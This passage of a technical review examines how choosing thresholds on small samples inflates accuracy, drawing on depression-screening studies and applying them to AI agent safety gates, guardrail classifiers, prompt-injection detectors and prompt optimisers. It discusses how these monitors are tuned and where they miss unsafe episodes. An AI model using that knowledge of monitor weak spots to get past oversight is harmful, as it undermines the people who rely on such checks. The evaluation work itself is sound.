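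The size of the bias also agrees with the earlier simulations. With 200 participants, sensitivity was 4.2 percentage points too high for the Edinburgh scale and 4.9 for the PHQ-9. One of the simulations that Bhandari reviewed used invented scores for 250 people, 10% of them with the condition, and overestimated sensitivity by 4.5 points. The comparison is approximate because that simulation measured sensitivity at a given specificity, but it suggests that the invented distributions were adequate for estimating the bias.

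### The same samples with a fixed cut-off

Small samples give noisy estimates however one chooses the cut-off. To isolate the effect of choosing, Levis and colleagues also measured accuracy in every sample at a cut-off of 8, whatever that sample's own best cut-off was. The table gives the average errors in percentage points:

| Participants | Sensitivity, best cut-off in sample | Specificity, best cut-off in sample | Sensitivity, cut-off of 8 | Specificity, cut-off of 8 |
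|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| 200 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 500 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

With the cut-off fixed, the bias nearly disappears at every sample size. The largest remaining error, −0.8, has a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 0.0 and may reflect which 1,000 samples the researchers drew. Bhandari and colleagues got the same result when they applied a cut-off of 11 to all their Edinburgh samples. The samples were the same in both comparisons, so the bias must come from choosing the cut-off and measuring its accuracy on the same data.

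A fixed cut-off removes the bias but not the noise. If a study of 100 people includes ten with depression and the true sensitivity is 80%, the standard error of the sensitivity estimate is still about 13 percentage points, so any single study of this size can be far off.

The accuracy estimate is also unbiased for any cut-off fixed in advance, including a poor one. The fixed cut-off in these experiments was the best in the pool, which nobody running a single small study would know. With a worse cut-off, the small-sample estimates would still have been correct on average, but the accuracy itself would have been lower.

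In an earlier PHQ-9 experiment, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2021) drew samples from 17,436 participants in 58 studies and compared the questionnaire's accuracy in the samples with its accuracy in the full pool at 10, the standard cut-off. Their conference abstract, *Bias in diagnostic accuracy estimates due to data-driven cutoff selection*, reports that sensitivity was 10, 8, 6 and 5 points too high at the four sample sizes, and specificity was 4 points too low at all of them. Bias from sampling noise should shrink as samples grow, but the error in specificity did not. This is probably because many samples produced cut-offs below 10, where sensitivity really is higher and specificity lower. If so, part of the reported bias was a true difference between cut-offs, and the 2024 figures are a better guide to the effect of selection.

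### Chance mistaken for differences between patients

Researchers who find an unusual cut-off in a small study often attribute it to something about their patients. Bhandari and colleagues reviewed 14 recent studies of the Edinburgh scale, with an average of 320 participants. The best cut-offs ranged from 8 to 13. Many of the studies that departed from the more standard cut-offs proposed a special one for their own patient group, and none attributed the difference to a small sample or to how the cut-off was chosen. Thirteen of the 14 abstracts, which may be all that a busy clinician reads, gave accuracy only for the best-performing cut-off.

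The habit is common with other questionnaires too. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 accuracy studies, 76% of which found a best cut-off different from the standard one. In 40% of those, the researchers recommended their own cut-off for the population they had studied. The review *Depression Screening and Patient Outcomes in Cancer* covers nine studies that looked for the best cut-off on the depression part of the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale. Each study had between 14 and 40 patients with major depression, and the best cut-offs ranged from 5 to 11.

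In the resampling experiments, every sample came from the same pool, so any variation in the best cut-off was due to chance. The best PHQ-9 cut-off ranged from 2 to 21 in samples of 100, compared with 3 to 18 in the 100 original studies, which had a median of 194 participants. This comparison is rough, because 1,000 samples will include more extreme results than 100 studies, and the original studies varied in size. Chance could produce most of the spread in the original studies, but the comparison can't rule out some real differences between them.

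Direct comparisons between groups provide better evidence. The researchers' large meta-analyses of individual participant data found no substantive differences in the questionnaires' accuracy by participant characteristics. They did find that the best PHQ-9 cut-off depended on how the original studies had diagnosed depression. It was 10 in studies with semi-structured interviews and 8 in studies with fully structured ones, which people without clinical training can conduct. Larger samples would not remove this difference, because the two kinds of interview label people differently.

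A team with an agent gate could make the same mistake. Suppose its best threshold is 0.55 on banking tasks and 0.70 on email tasks. Before setting separate thresholds, the team can pool the episodes, repeatedly split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and find the best threshold in each group. Each split should keep related tasks together. If the two thresholds often differ by 0.15 or more, the team has little reason to think that banking and email need different ones. The team should also check that both sets use the same rule for labelling episodes unsafe, since a different rule can move the best threshold just as a different interview did.

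### The case for a standard cut-off

When small studies all use a standard cut-off, each gives an unbiased estimate of the same quantity, and a meta-analysis can combine these estimates into a precise one. This works less well when studies report only the cut-offs that did best in their own samples. A high cut-off such as 14 tends to do best in samples where people with depression happened to score high, so the studies that report it overstate its sensitivity, while a low cut-off tends to do best where they happened to score low, so its sensitivity is understated. Levis and colleagues note that earlier research found both distortions in practice. They recommend that researchers report accuracy at every possible cut-off, which would also let readers apply whichever one they prefer.

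The standard cut-off may not be a good one, though. The two familiar cut-offs for the Edinburgh scale, 10 and 13, come from its original validation study, which had 84 participants, 24 of them with definite or probable major depression. Thirteen is more commonly used, but in the pooled data sensitivity plus specificity is highest at 11. If 10% of women have major depression, about 35% of those who score at least 10 will have it, compared with about 60% of those who score at least 13. The higher cut-off means fewer unnecessary follow-ups but more missed cases. Maximising sensitivity plus specificity treats the two rates as equally important, but a clinic may have good reason to care more about one of these errors than the other.

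Some preset cut-offs do well on new data. The cut-off for the feline disease test in *Beyond Modified Transudates* reached a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 88.1%, as good as any cut-off chosen afterwards. In the same study, the probability that a cat with the disease scores higher than one without it was 0.964 in the median bootstrap sample. The middle 95% of values ran only from 0.924 to 0.990, although the best cut-off varied greatly. A small sample may therefore be enough to show that a score is useful, but too small to show where to put the threshold.

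Other standard cut-offs do badly. Only three of the cancer studies tested a standard cut-off, either 8 or 11, on the same hospital depression scale, and they found sensitivities between 7% and 50%. Fixing a cut-off in advance makes it possible to measure such a failure fairly, but does not prevent it.

### How far the results apply to agent gates

Agent teams choose gate thresholds by the same rule, and they also have few positive cases. The samples of 200 people had about 20 to 25 with depression, similar to the 20 unsafe episodes in the worked example. Measured utility in these samples was 0.03 to 0.05 too high on average, close to the 0.03 to 0.07 calculated for two to four equally good thresholds. But the samples had about 175 to 180 people without depression, while the worked example had 40 safe episodes, so the agent team's measured false-alarm rates would be noisier.

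Questionnaire scores are whole numbers on a fixed scale, so there are only about 30 possible cut-offs. With enough data, the best cut-off in the sample will almost always be the best in the population. A gate that produces finely graded scores has many more possible thresholds, and the error in the chosen threshold shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, though the extra thresholds add only modestly to the bias.

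A bigger difference is that Bhandari, Levis and their colleagues drew each participant independently from the pool, whereas agent episodes often share a task or an attacker's goal. With the modest correlation assumed earlier, AgentDojo's 629 security cases carried about as much information as 115 independent ones. A team with several hundred such cases should therefore expect errors closer to those for 100 participants than for 500. The researchers also checked their results against the same population they had drawn every sample from, so the results don't cover what happens when an agent meets new kinds of tasks or attacks after release.

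Agent gates also have no obvious equivalent to a standard cut-off. A PHQ-9 score of 10 comes from the same nine questions in every clinic, but a risk score of 0.62 depends on the judge model and its instructions. A threshold of 0.62 would therefore stop different shares of safe episodes on different gates. Teams can instead agree on an acceptable error rate in advance and set each gate's threshold to meet it.

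## Choosing a threshold by F1 when unsafe episodes are rare

The depression researchers chose cut-offs by maximising Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) describes this as the most widely used way to pick a threshold from the trade-off between detection and false alarms. Many developers of AI guardrails maximise F1 instead. When unsafe episodes are rare and the gate is poor, a threshold that catches almost none of them can score the highest F1 because it flagged one by chance.

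### Precision and F1

Precision is the share of flagged episodes that really are unsafe. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, an average that is low whenever either of them is low. In terms of counts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of unsafe episodes the gate flags, FP the number of safe episodes it flags, and FN the number of unsafe episodes it misses.

The gate from the worked example catches 80% of unsafe episodes and flags 10% of safe ones. With 50 unsafe and 50 safe episodes, it catches 40, misses 10 and raises 5 false alarms, so its precision is 89% and its F1 is 0.84. With 10 unsafe and 90 safe episodes, it catches 8, misses 2 and raises 9 false alarms, so its precision is 47% and its F1 is 0.59. Youden's index is 0.70 in both cases.

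The F1 formula leaves out safe episodes that the gate correctly allows. This appeals to developers when unsafe episodes are rare, because a gate can't get a high score just by allowing the many safe ones. But it also means that the F1 of random guessing depends on the proportion of unsafe episodes. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) uses Youden's index instead, partly because it is zero for random guessing whatever the proportion.

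### A gate whose scores carry no information

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) studies the extreme case of a classifier whose scores are unrelated to the true labels. At any threshold, a gate with such scores flags a random share q of episodes. If b is the base rate, the share of episodes that are unsafe, the gate's F1 in a large sample is 2bq/(b + q). This rises with q, so flagging every episode maximizes F1, at 2b/(1 + b). With a base rate of 10%, that is 0.18.

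Maximising F1 can produce a gate that flags nearly everything, which is useless in practice. Lipton and colleagues trained a model to tag biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms and chose thresholds to maximise the average F1 across terms. The model had almost no ability to predict some rare terms, and the thresholds that maximised F1 for those terms were close to zero, so it assigned several of them, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles.

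### When one lucky episode wins

A team that sets its threshold from a sample can make the opposite mistake. Suppose it has n episodes, of which bn are unsafe, and sorts them by their uninformative scores. The lowest threshold flags every episode, so TP = bn, FP = (1 − b)n and FN = 0. The F1 at this threshold is 2b/(1 + b), as before.

The highest threshold flags only the top-scored episode. Since the scores are uninformative, this episode is unsafe with probability b. If it is unsafe, TP = 1 and FP = 0. Lipton and colleagues take the number of missed unsafe episodes to be about bn, which gives an F1 of 2/(2 + bn). The highest threshold then beats the lowest one if:

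2/(2 + bn) > 2b/(1 + b)

1 + b > 2b + b²n

n < (1 − b)/b²

The limit is 0.9/0.01 = 90 episodes at a base rate of 10%, 0.95/0.0025 = 380 at 5%, and 9,900 at 1%. Halving the base rate roughly quadruples the number of episodes needed. If the count of missed episodes excludes the one the gate caught, the limit becomes 1/b², which is 100 episodes at 10% and 400 at 5%. The paper also gives a version of the bound with a square root, which does not match this derivation.

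Below the limit, more data doesn't make this mistake less likely. At a base rate of 10%, the top-scored episode has a 10% chance of being unsafe whether the team has 30 episodes or 80. Whenever it is unsafe, flagging it alone gives a higher F1 than flagging everything.

Suppose this happens with 90 episodes, 9 of them unsafe. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 18/99 = 0.18, while flagging only the top episode, which is unsafe, gives 2/10 = 0.20. On new episodes, the higher threshold would flag about one in 90 at random, for an F1 of about 0.02. If the team chose the higher threshold, the optimism would be 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18, and the regret relative to flagging everything would be 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.16.

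Other high thresholds can also score well by chance. In a split with 9 unsafe episodes among 90, there is a 38% chance that at least one threshold flagging 12 or fewer episodes has a higher F1 than flagging everything, although a lower threshold may score higher still. With 20 unsafe episodes among 200, the chance is still about 10%. The risk therefore seems to decline more gradually than it does at the limit, where Lipton and colleagues describe a sharp change.

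They also ran a simulation 10,000 times at each base rate, with a million examples per run. Each example had a random score unrelated to its label, and they picked the threshold with the highest F1. As the base rate fell, the chosen thresholds shifted from flagging almost everything to flagging almost nothing, even though flagging everything was always the best policy by F1. By the formula, the limit for a million examples is a base rate of about 0.1%, or 1,000 positive examples. So even a very large dataset may be too small if positives are rare enough.

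### Why accuracy is less exposed

Accuracy is the share of all episodes that the gate classifies correctly, so it weights every episode equally at every threshold. Lipton and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of candidate thresholds, the chance of picking the wrong one when maximizing accuracy falls exponentially as the sample grows. The most likely wrong picks are also close to the best threshold. F1 depends heavily on the labels of the few flagged episodes when the threshold is high, but on nearly the whole sample when it is low. Measured F1 is therefore noisier at high thresholds, which makes them more likely to score highest by chance.

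F1 also rises most with the first catch. With 9 unsafe episodes and no false alarms, the first catch raises F1 from 0 to 0.20, while the ninth raises it only from 0.94 to 1. Accuracy rises by the same amount with each catch. In the split of 90, flagging nothing has an accuracy of 90.0%, and a threshold that flags one unsafe episode by chance raises this to 91.1%. On new episodes, that threshold would have an accuracy of about 89.1%, less than one percentage point below flagging nothing.

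Accuracy is still a poor choice for a gate when unsafe episodes are rare, since a gate that flags nothing scores 90% on a split with 9 unsafe and 81 safe episodes. Youden's index avoids this problem. If the scores are uninformative, its true value is zero at every threshold, so no threshold is worse than another by that measure. But the highest measured index would still average about 0.2 on this split, which could make a useless gate look slightly useful.

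### Gates with informative scores

Lipton and colleagues write that their argument holds more generally, but their simulation covers only uninformative scores. A gate that separates safe from unsafe episodes reasonably well is much less exposed. The worked example included a gate with normally distributed scores, where the unsafe scores were 2.12 standard deviations higher on average. With unlimited data, the best thresholds for this gate would be:

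| Score maximised | Unsafe share of episodes | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| F1 | 50% | 88% | 18% |
| F1 | 10% | 65% | 4% |
| Youden's index | any | 86% | 14% |

At a base rate of 10%, the best F1 is 0.64. In a split of 90 episodes, flagging everything gives an F1 of only 0.18, and flagging only one episode, which is unsafe, gives 0.20. Neither extreme is likely to have the highest F1, so noise mainly affects the choice among thresholds that perform reasonably well.

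The danger returns as the scores become less informative. This can happen when a team sets a separate threshold for each kind of attack. A gate that works well overall may have nearly uninformative scores for a rare kind, as the tagging model did for "Platypus", and the team may have only a few examples of that kind.

The best threshold by F1 depends on the mix of episodes, as the table also shows. Lipton and colleagues prove that this threshold is half the highest achievable F1 if a gate's scores are accurate probabilities. For this gate, the threshold is a 43% probability of being unsafe when half of all episodes are unsafe, and 32% when a tenth are. These probabilities already include the effect of the base rate. On the gate's original score, the threshold is higher when unsafe episodes are rarer, which is why both rates in the table fall. The best threshold by Youden's index stays at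 the score that is equally common among safe and unsafe episodes.

A team that tunes F1 on a balanced split may therefore choose the wrong threshold for data in which most episodes are safe. Adding more episodes in the same proportions would not fix this, because the error comes from the proportions rather than from sampling noise.

F1 also weights missed unsafe episodes (FN) and false alarms (FP) equally. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calculates the F1-maximising threshold for its monitor, but also offers an alternative that favours detection, because a missed event is often worse than a false alarm.

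### Three guardrail papers from 2026

Recent guardrail papers use both scores, and they differ in whether they test the chosen threshold on separate data.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka et al., 2026) used Youden's index to choose thresholds for three classifiers that detect toxic text. The classifiers were trained on one dataset and evaluated on 100 harmful and 100 benign records from another. The chosen thresholds were 0.48 for the classifier based on BERT, 0.37 for GPT-2 and 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B. The appendix mentions no other evaluation data and no separate test of the thresholds. If the thresholds were also chosen on these 200 records, the reported accuracy may be slightly too high. For BERT, the index was 0.80 with a standard error of about 0.04, so the overestimate is probably a few hundredths at most.

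Kezins and colleagues also set a more cautious threshold at the lowest score of any harmful record in the evaluation set, so it detected all 100. If those 100 are a fair sample, a new harmful record has about a 1% chance of scoring below the threshold. Among the roughly 10,000 harmful records they used in another part of the study, several scored between 0.002 and 0.070, below the cautious thresholds of all three classifiers, which would therefore have missed them.

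Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested a gate based on Jev, a model that answers a developer's question with a probability. They used 720 harmful and 250 safe prompts and chose thresholds by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and safe prompts. The simplest gate had one threshold and scored 0.9485. A more complex gate, which also reviewed some of the guarded model's answers, had three thresholds and scored 0.9512 at best.

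Cognetti and Krishnamachari measured both scores on the prompts they had used to choose the thresholds, and call those thresholds exploratory. The search over three thresholds in steps of 0.01 covered roughly half a million combinations, though many would have given identical decisions. The 0.0027 difference between the two versions is therefore weak evidence that the extra thresholds help. However, many neighbouring combinations also scored well, so the best result was not an isolated peak.

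They ran a separate test, but with a different rule for choosing thresholds. On 60% of the prompts, they tuned the gate to refuse at most 10% of the safe ones. On the remaining 40%, it refused 14 of 100 safe prompts. They attribute the excess to the small number of safe prompts. If the true refusal rate were 10%, 14 or more refusals would occur about 12% of the time, so the excess could easily be chance. The test doesn't show how well thresholds chosen by macro-F1 would do on new prompts.

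In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) provide the clearest test of an F1-maximising threshold. They studied detectors of prompt injection, the kind of hidden instruction used in AgentDojo's attacks. They chose each threshold on 3,989 validation prompts, then measured F1 on 3,918 separate test prompts. About half of the prompts in each set were attacks.

A detector based on the language model DeBERTa had best thresholds of 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904 across five training runs with different random seeds. Despite this spread, F1 on the test prompts averaged 0.988 with a standard deviation below 0.001, and a fixed threshold of 0.5 gave the same average. The threshold mattered little because F1 was nearly flat over a wide range of thresholds. The detector also tended to give scores near 0 or 1. Even when benign prompts were designed to resemble attacks, one version scored about 95% of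 them at most 0.1 or at least 0.9.

Each of the five training runs produced a different detector, and all five used the same validation prompts, so the spread in thresholds doesn't measure sampling noise alone. The threshold for a simpler word-based detector was 0.518 every time, but only because retraining it produced the same model. Neither result shows how far the threshold would move with another sample of validation prompts.

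The good test results also did not hold for every kind of prompt. At the chosen thresholds, the DeBERTa detector blocked an average of 33% of benign prompts about security and related topics from public datasets. Shire and Kim found that no threshold could bring this rate below 10% while keeping F1 on the test prompts at 0.95 or higher, so a larger validation set would not have solved the problem. They also calculated that if attacks were rarer than in the test set, precision would be 89% with one attack in ten prompts, but only 7% with one in 1,000. At that lower rate, the same detector's F1 would be about 0.13.

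## Prompt optimisers that reuse a small selection set

Teams that build a gate tune its threshold and also reword the judge model's instructions, which software can do for them. A prompt optimiser has a language model write new versions of an instruction, scores each one on a set of examples and keeps the best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how far the scores that guide this kind of search exceed the true accuracy of the prompts it finds.

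These experiments tune prompts for text classification and school maths, not thresholds for agent safety. But both kinds of search keep whichever candidate scores highest on a finite sample. The main difference is the number of candidates. A threshold sweep over 60 episodes has at most 61 different results, whereas an optimiser can keep generating new prompts, each building on versions that did well on the same examples.

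### How the loop works

In most of the experiments, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters both solved the tasks and rewrote its own instruction. The first instruction is a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model is given the current instruction, a description of the task and four examples it got wrong, and writes four new versions. The program scores them all on the same selection set every round. The best version replaces the current instruction (the incumbent) if it scores higher. This is greedy acceptance, the rule that *PACE* tested on agents that edit themselves. Over 20 rounds, the program compares about 80 versions on the same few items.

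Hu and Tang used three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). For each task, they also held out 600 items from selection. Accuracy on these items estimates an instruction's true score, so the selection-set score minus held-out accuracy estimates the optimism.

In some runs, every candidate was scored on the held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, at least on TREC. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they would replace, depending on the model and task. The optimiser therefore depends on its selection set to keep rejecting harmful rewrites.

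### How much one selection overstates the gain

Hu and Tang model a candidate's measured gain over the incumbent as a sum of three parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + individual error

The shared error arises because all four candidates are compared with the same incumbent on the same items. If the incumbent happens to do badly on those items, all four look better than they are. The individual error depends on how well the items happen to suit each candidate, and it made up 44% to 60% of the error variance in most of the runs.

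Suppose the candidates' true gains have a standard deviation of s and their individual errors a standard deviation of e. The candidate with the highest measured gain then overstates its true gain by this amount on average:

overstatement = κσ(1 − h²) + average shared error

- σ = √(s² + e²) is the spread of measured gains within a round.
- κ is the expected maximum from the worked example, which is 1.03 for four candidates.
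- h² = s²/(s² + e²) is the share of that spread due to real differences.

The product κσ is the best candidate's expected lead over the round's average, and 1 − h² is the fraction of that lead due to chance. The average shared error is zero if the items are new.

For example, suppose s is 5 percentage points and the individual error has a variance of 0.05 per item, which is within the range Hu and Tang observed. With 16 items, e is 5.6 points, and the best of four candidates leads the average by 7.7 points, of which 4.3 are overstatement due to chance. With 256 items, e is 1.4 points and the overstatement is 0.4 points. Using 16 times as many items therefore reduces the overstatement by a factor of about 11. If the candidates were equally good, the factor would be 4.

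The formula applies to the best candidate in a round, whether or not it beats the incumbent. The overestimate is larger for accepted changes, because a harmful change passes only when measurement error makes it look beneficial. If a rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the rewrite will look like an improvement 16% of the time. The average error in those cases is 7.6 points.

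Hu and Tang tested the model on changes that greedy loops accepted in the first round, taking the distribution of true gains from separate pilot runs. With 16 items, the average overstatement was 9.1 points and the model predicted 9.0. With 64 items the figures were 3.2 and 3.8, and with 256 they were 0.1 and 1.3. The predictions were much less accurate for single tasks. On Banking77 with 16 items, the gains from four accepted changes were overstated by 12.9 points on average, while the model predicted 7.0. A team could use the model to judge how large the problem is likely to be, but not to correct the score from one run.

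### The pre-registered runs

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and tests before starting the main study. They ran the greedy loop eight times for each set size and each of four combinations of model and task. The failed examples shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table gives averages in percentage points, where the excess is the final selection-set score minus held-out accuracy:

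| Model and task | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 64 | True gain, 256 | Excess, 16 items | Excess, 64 | Excess, 256 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction in this gap was statistically significant in three of the four combinations, but not on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

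The effect on true performance was less consistent. On TREC, loops with 256 items found instructions that were 6 to 10 points better than those found with 16, so the small set caused real losses as well as inflated scores. On GSM8K, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. On Banking77, no set size led to a real improvement, but the selection-set score rose by 12.5 points with 16 items, which would have misled a team that watched only this score.

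### What happens when the items stay the same

Reusing the same items across rounds lets errors accumulate. With 16 items, the incumbent instruction's score was inflated by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10, and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20. These figures are relative to the starting instruction's error on the same items.

The overstatement grows more slowly because later changes add less to it. Changes accepted against an incumbent that had already won on the same 16 items overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 points in the model for similar changes measured on new items.

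Hu and Tang suggest a mechanism they call lock-in. Once a lucky instruction becomes the incumbent, every later candidate has to beat its inflated score. Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 60%, but it answers 12 of the 16 selection items correctly. An instruction with a true accuracy of 66% needs at least 13 correct answers to replace it. If the two instructions' results on these items are independent, the chance of this is about 15%. If the incumbent had answered 10 correctly, which is close to its true accuracy, the chance would have been about 52%.

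Lock-in can also protect the loop, since most later rewrites are harmful. In a small exploratory comparison on one task, TREC, Hu and Tang drew 64 new items every round instead of reusing the same 64. Over three runs, the loop with new items accepted 33 changes and had a true gain of 14.4 points, compared with 16 changes and 21.3 points when the items were reused. However, the loops with new items also had fewer valid candidates per round, and none of the experiments isolates lock-in as the cause.

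### Stricter acceptance rules

If greedy acceptance lets through candidates that improved only by chance, one remedy is to require stronger evidence. *PACE* proposes a rule based on an imaginary bet. The rule compares a candidate with the incumbent on the same items and ignores any item that both get right or both get wrong. The stake starts at 1, grows by 50% each time only the candidate is right, and shrinks by 50% each time only the incumbent is right. The program accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20.

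If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bet is fair at best, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This bound holds no matter when the program stops, so the program can stop early once the evidence is strong enough. The bound covers one candidate on new items, not a whole run, so the rule could still accept one of 20 useless candidates on average.

*PACE* tested the betting rule by giving agents a harmful instruction that an edit could remove, with 40 development items and five runs per model. The rule accepted that one improvement and nothing else. Greedy acceptance also accepted other changes, and 30% to 42% of all those it accepted were false gains. For the 3-billion-parameter agent, accuracy rose by 74 points with the betting rule and 54 with greedy acceptance, although the difference is within the variation between runs. When the available improvement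 was only about 18 points, the betting rule gained 14 on average, while greedy acceptance gained all 18.

Hu and Tang's whole runs gave stricter rules less support. They compared three with greedy acceptance:

- McNemar's test accepts a candidate only if its advantage over the incumbent is statistically significant at the 5% level.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on half of the items and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half.
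- A Bayesian rule uses pilot runs to estimate how harmful rewrites usually are, and accepts a candidate only if its expected true gain is positive.

With 16 items, none of the alternatives beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. The Bayesian rule finished 2.1 points behind on average, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points behind to 0.1 ahead. Select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points behind, which could be chance. On TREC, McNemar's test lowered the smaller model's score by 7.4 points and the larger model's by 12.3. The test accepted only two changes across the smaller model's eight runs, while greedy acceptance accepted 22, so the test missed most of the real improvements.

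The same kinds of rule had done better on single decisions. With 16 new items for each decision, greedy acceptance lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points on average, while the Bayesian rule raised it by 0.28. Hu and Tang tested the published *PACE* rule only in this way, and it raised accuracy by 0.02 points. It almost always kept the existing instruction because it needs at least eight more wins than losses to accept a change, which 16 items rarely provide.

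The two papers' results are compatible. Half of *PACE*'s experiments had one large improvement available and the rest had none, which suits a cautious rule. TREC had several smaller improvements, which a cautious rule tends to miss. Lock-in may also have made greedy acceptance more cautious over whole runs, so a stricter rule had less to add.

### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang found the same overstatement in two published optimisers. GEPA rewrites a prompt after reflecting on its failures, and returns the version with the best score on a validation set that it reuses throughout the search. MIPROv2 writes a fixed pool of instructions at the start and then searches among them using validation scores. Both used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to solve the tasks and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model to write prompts. The table gives average gains over the starting prompt in percentage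 points, from five runs of each kind:

| Optimiser and task | Validation items | Gain in validation score | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
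| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 validation items, GEPA's scores were far too high, but its prompts were about as good as those found with 256. Both settings had the same limit of 2,250 scored answers, and checking each prompt on 256 items used these up quickly, so GEPA accumulated 91 candidate prompts with the small set and only 9 with the large one. Trying more prompts may have made up for the noisier selection.

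MIPROv2 chose from almost the same pool of instructions whichever validation set it used, so its results show the harm from noisy selection more directly. On TREC, the larger set led to prompts that scored 5.6 points higher on held-out items, and it led to better prompts in all five runs. Small sets also produce ties. In three of the ten runs with 16 items, between six and nine candidates shared the top score, and MIPROv2 kept the first of them, which was the starting prompt.

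The overstatement was most misleading when little room for improvement remained. When GEPA used 16 items and started from a strong prompt it had already optimised, its validation score rose by 25 points on both tasks, while true accuracy rose by 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77. GEPA's original paper measured accuracy on separate test sets, so these results don't undermine the gains it reported.

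Neither these runs nor the loops involved agents. An agent can succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, which adds noise to each candidate's score. If the candidates' true gains varied as much with agents, Hu and Tang's model would give a larger overstatement.

### Measuring the final prompt

Because stricter selection did not reliably help, Hu and Tang recommend reporting a separate measurement. They scored the starting instruction and the incumbent after 19 rounds on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as a loop with 16 selection items used to compare candidates.

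The average bias in the measured gain fell from 10.8 points to zero. The typical error in a single run fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, but the average true gain was only 6.2 points, so a team could still easily mistake a useless change for a good one. With 128 unused items, the typical error was 4.4 points. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

New items remove selection bias only if the scores themselves are unbiased. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, stress this condition for estimates of how well a decision policy would work. If the judge that labels episodes systematically favours one style of answer, it will do so on unused episodes too.

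Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a more elaborate method called SIREN. Once an optimiser has produced its shortlist of prompts, SIREN takes evaluation items that the optimiser never saw and splits them in half at random. It uses scores on one half to weight each prompt, then calculates the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other half. It repeats this ten times and averages the results. The confidence interval allows for noise in both the weights and the scores.

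Tests of SIREN used maths and law questions, 11 models and two optimisers. Choosing the shortlist's best prompt and reporting its score on the same evaluation items gave figures 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value on average, while SIREN stayed within 0.2 points. But the reference value was the expected result of SIREN's own weighting rule, and the default weights are nearly equal. For example, prompts that score 40% and 30% get weights of about 52% and 48%. SIREN's result is therefore close to the shortlist's average score, whereas most teams would deploy the best prompt.

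When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the true value of the quantity it estimates, the typical errors were almost equal, at 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Most of the original gap therefore came from the different weighting rules. The winner's score probably did well because the optimiser had not tuned the prompts on those items. SIREN's guarantees assume a finished search and a fixed shortlist, so they don't describe how results would vary between runs of the optimiser.

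### Limiting what each score reveals

A team that can't get new items can instead limit how much it learns from the old ones. As an extreme example of why this matters, suppose a contest has 100 yes-or-no test questions and a contestant submits 100 sets of random guesses. The best set will get about 62% right. The contestant can also use the scores to combine all 100 sets, reversing every answer in those that scored below half and then taking a majority vote on each question. The combined answers will get about 79% right on these questions, but would do no better than chance on new ones.

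Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind in their 2015 paper on the Ladder, a method for running contest leaderboards. The Ladder publishes a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so contestants learn almost nothing from most random guesses. Their bound on the leaderboard's error grows very slowly with the number of submissions. But it shrinks only with the cube root of the number of test items, so it is more useful for thousands of items than for 16.

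Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout algorithm, Thresholdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). When an analyst asks for a score, the algorithm compares the scores on the training data and the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals very little about the holdout. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.

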